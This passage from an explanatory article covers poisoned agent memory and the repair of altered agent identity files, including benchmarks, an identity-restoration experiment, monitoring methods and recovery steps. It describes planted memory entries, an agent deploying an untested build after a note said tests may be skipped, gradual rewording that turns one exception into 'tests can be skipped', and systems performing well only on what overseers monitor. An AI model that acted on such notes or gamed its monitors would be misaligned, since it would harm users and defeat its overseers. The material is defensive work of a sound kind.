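Provenance can make the search easier. *memorywire* reports results from PurgeBench, a test by the same author in which seven cleanup procedures tried to repair a memory store containing 30 planted entries. The score combines the share of bad entries removed ($ER$), the share of useful memory kept ($UR$) and resistance to the bad entries coming back ($RR$):

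$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR.$$

Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. No automatic procedure could remove a bad instruction from an otherwise useful, trusted note without destroying the useful part. The release agent's weekly summary could easily be this kind of note, and *memorywire* sets such notes aside for a person to review.

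### Restoring only the identity file

The natural first response to an unwanted edit to an agent's identity file is to restore the file. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam tested whether this returns the agent's behavior to normal when its memory is left unchanged.

The original self-description told the agent to be careful, to ask questions when the stakes were high and to be open about what it didn't know. The edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with as few caveats as possible. Under the edited description, the agent received repeated messages from a user who wanted fast, confident answers, and it decided which of them to store. Tallam then restored the original description and left the memory unchanged.

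GPT-4.1-mini played the agent in five tasks:

- rolling out a security patch on incomplete data
- handling a suspicious payment
- advising a customer after a possible data breach
- approving a contract with a vague clause
- deploying a hotfix that had received only a quick test

GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7. The "edited trait" in the table is how strongly an answer showed the decisive, low-caveat style.

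| Condition | Edited trait | Bias toward action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

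To measure how much of the shift remained, Tallam divided the distance from the baseline after the restoration by the distance before it:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

A value of 0 would mean the agent had returned completely to its old behavior, and a value of 1 would mean restoring the file had changed nothing. About two-thirds of the shift remained, and the agent's answers now matched its own description poorly.

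This is a small experiment by one author, with one model family, five tasks and a model as the judge. The judge's instructions also contrasted decisive action with careful deliberation, so the judge may have scored some short answers as careless even though their advice was sound.

Some of the persistence may be proper learning. The stored notes recorded what the user really wanted, and one message explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness in a first response. An assistant that forgot this whenever someone corrected its identity file would be worse at its job. But a request for short answers doesn't justify overlooking uncertainty, and the agent's score for awareness of uncertainty stayed at 4.0 on tasks where the restored description called for caution.

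Tallam could have helped separate the two readings by giving the same messages to an agent that had the original description throughout. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the user's preferences alone could account for the remaining shift. If it had scored close to 2.0, the edited description must have affected what the agent stored or how it worded its notes. Until someone runs this comparison, 0.68 is better read as evidence that memory can preserve a shift after the original description is restored than as a measure of harm.

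Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with no judge. The memory was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, so it contained no preferences to learn. Tallam used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to measure how far each answer had moved in meaning from the baseline answer. The average ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Haiku.

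The edited description may explain little of this effect, even though the result looks like a replication. After the restoration, answers were about as far from the baseline as when the agent had the edited description and no memory. Tallam accepts that adding almost any text to the context could have shifted the answers. The pilot also had no condition that restored the description and cleared the memory.

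Tallam points out that, because the model keeps nothing between calls, such a condition would send it the same input as the baseline. If the operator restores everything the harness sends to the model, and the model itself hasn't changed, its behavior should return to what it was, apart from random variation, but it is difficult to find everything that needs restoring.

### Four ways to monitor changes

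The simplest check is a file hash. Before each session, the harness hashes every locked file and compares the result with the hash of the approved version. A mismatch should stop the session, because nobody should have changed a locked file without approval. Hashes are less useful for the working memory, which changes all day, because a new hash shows only that there is a change to review.

A reviewer can then read the differences, with the source next to each change as in the history above. *memorywire* can hold a proposed write outside the agent's searchable memory until a reviewer has compared it with the current contents and approved it. An optional feature approves a type of change automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision often enough. The release team should turn this feature off for notes about tests or permissions, where a harmful entry can closely resemble dozens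 of harmless ones.

A reviewer who reads one edit at a time can still miss a slow change. The agent might write "login test skipped once for release 4.2", shorten this to "login test skipped with permission", then write "login test can be skipped", and finally "tests can be skipped". Each edit changes only a few words, but comparing the current file with an approved version from the start of the month shows the whole change. Tallam recommends similarly comparing an agent's behavior with a baseline and sending an alert when it has moved too far.

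Behavioral tests are the most informative check because only they show what the agent does with the text. The operator keeps a fixed set of tasks, such as one that gives the agent a failing login test and a working deployment command in a test environment, and runs them after each change to an identity file or a release procedure. One nightly run can cover all changes to minor notes. The harness should discard whatever the agent saves during these runs, or the agent may remember the tests.

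Repeating a test makes it more likely to reveal a bad note. If the note makes the agent deploy in 20% of runs, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time, while ten independent runs catch it with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If the note has an effect in 5% of runs, ten runs catch it only 40% of the time. Tallam also warns that a system can come to perform well on whatever its overseers monitor most, so the operator should add some new tasks to the fixed ones.

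### How many alerts are real

Teams that cannot read every change will want a detector to choose which ones to review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents make 200 memory edits a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful edits and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. There is one harmful edit every five days on average, so the detector produces 0.18 correct alerts a day. The other 199.8 edits produce about four false alarms a day. The share of alerts that are correct, known as precision, is

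$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.043.$$

Only about one in 23 alerts is real. Four false alarms a day are few enough to read, but a reviewer who has dismissed twenty in a row may well dismiss the next alert without looking. The detector also misses a harmful edit about once every 50 days.

Catching more of the harmful edits hardly changes the precision. If the detector caught 99% of them, precision would rise only to 4.7%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 31%.

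The team can also run the detector on fewer edits. If only ten of the 200 daily edits concern tests, permissions or deployment, and those ten include all the harmful ones, the original detector would produce about one false alarm every five days, and 48% of its alerts would be real. This assumption is optimistic, since a false server address could also do harm. But with ten such edits a day, a person could read them all and use the detector for the other 190.

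### Restoring the release agent

Deleting a bad entry is often only part of the repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a deleted memory can survive in a summary, an embedding, a cached context, a copied note or a shared file. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds conversation logs and general lessons the agent has drawn from experience. The operator can find many of these copies by following the sources recorded in the history, but may miss a summary with no recorded source.

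Suppose the release agent has deployed an untested build because of the note "tests may be skipped". The operator can restore it in this order:

1. Stop the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled tasks, and withdraw its permission to deploy. A session that is still running has the bad note in its context and could write it back to memory after the cleanup.

2. Copy the current memory, its version history, the session transcripts and the action logs to a place the agent cannot reach. Some of this evidence may disappear during the rollback or expire later.

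3. Find the first bad version and everything the agent derived from it. In the example, version 43 is the first bad one, so version 42 is the restore point. If the identity file has also changed, choose a date when both it and the memory were sound.

4. Restore the memory, then review the later entries and put the good ones back, such as the database contact. An entry that rests partly on the bad note can stay if it also has independent support. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a repair method along these lines, which keeps independently supported results and repeats only the steps that affect the answer.

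5. Delete summaries that include the bad note and write new ones from the original messages and test results. Rebuild the search index, clear cached contexts, and check shared stores and other agents' memories for copies. Keep the old transcripts as evidence, but don't let the harness resume them.

6. Read the instructions in every scheduled task that the agent created or changed after the restore point. A nightly job that says to deploy without the login test has its own copy of the bad rule, and restoring the memory won't change it. Cancel or rewrite any task like this before turning the scheduler back on.

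7. List what the agent did after the restore point, including deployments, messages, permission changes and edits to code. Put the last tested build back into production if that is safe, run the skipped tests on the bad build, and withdraw any permissions the agent granted. Changes to customer data may need a separate repair, because putting back an old build doesn't reverse them. Nobody can unsend a message, so the manager should correct any false report and tell the people who relied on it.

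8. Remove or block the original source. If the advice came from a web page, the agent could find the page and save the advice again. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording what triggered a deletion, the evidence for it, the claims and actions it affected, and the recovery steps. Keep this record outside the agent's memory, since it would otherwise bring back the wording that the team has just removed.

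9. Start a new session in the test environment and search the memory for the bad claim. Then run the fixed test tasks several times and compare the results with those from before the incident. If the agent waits for the login test every time, give back its permission to deploy, and have a person approve the first few releases.
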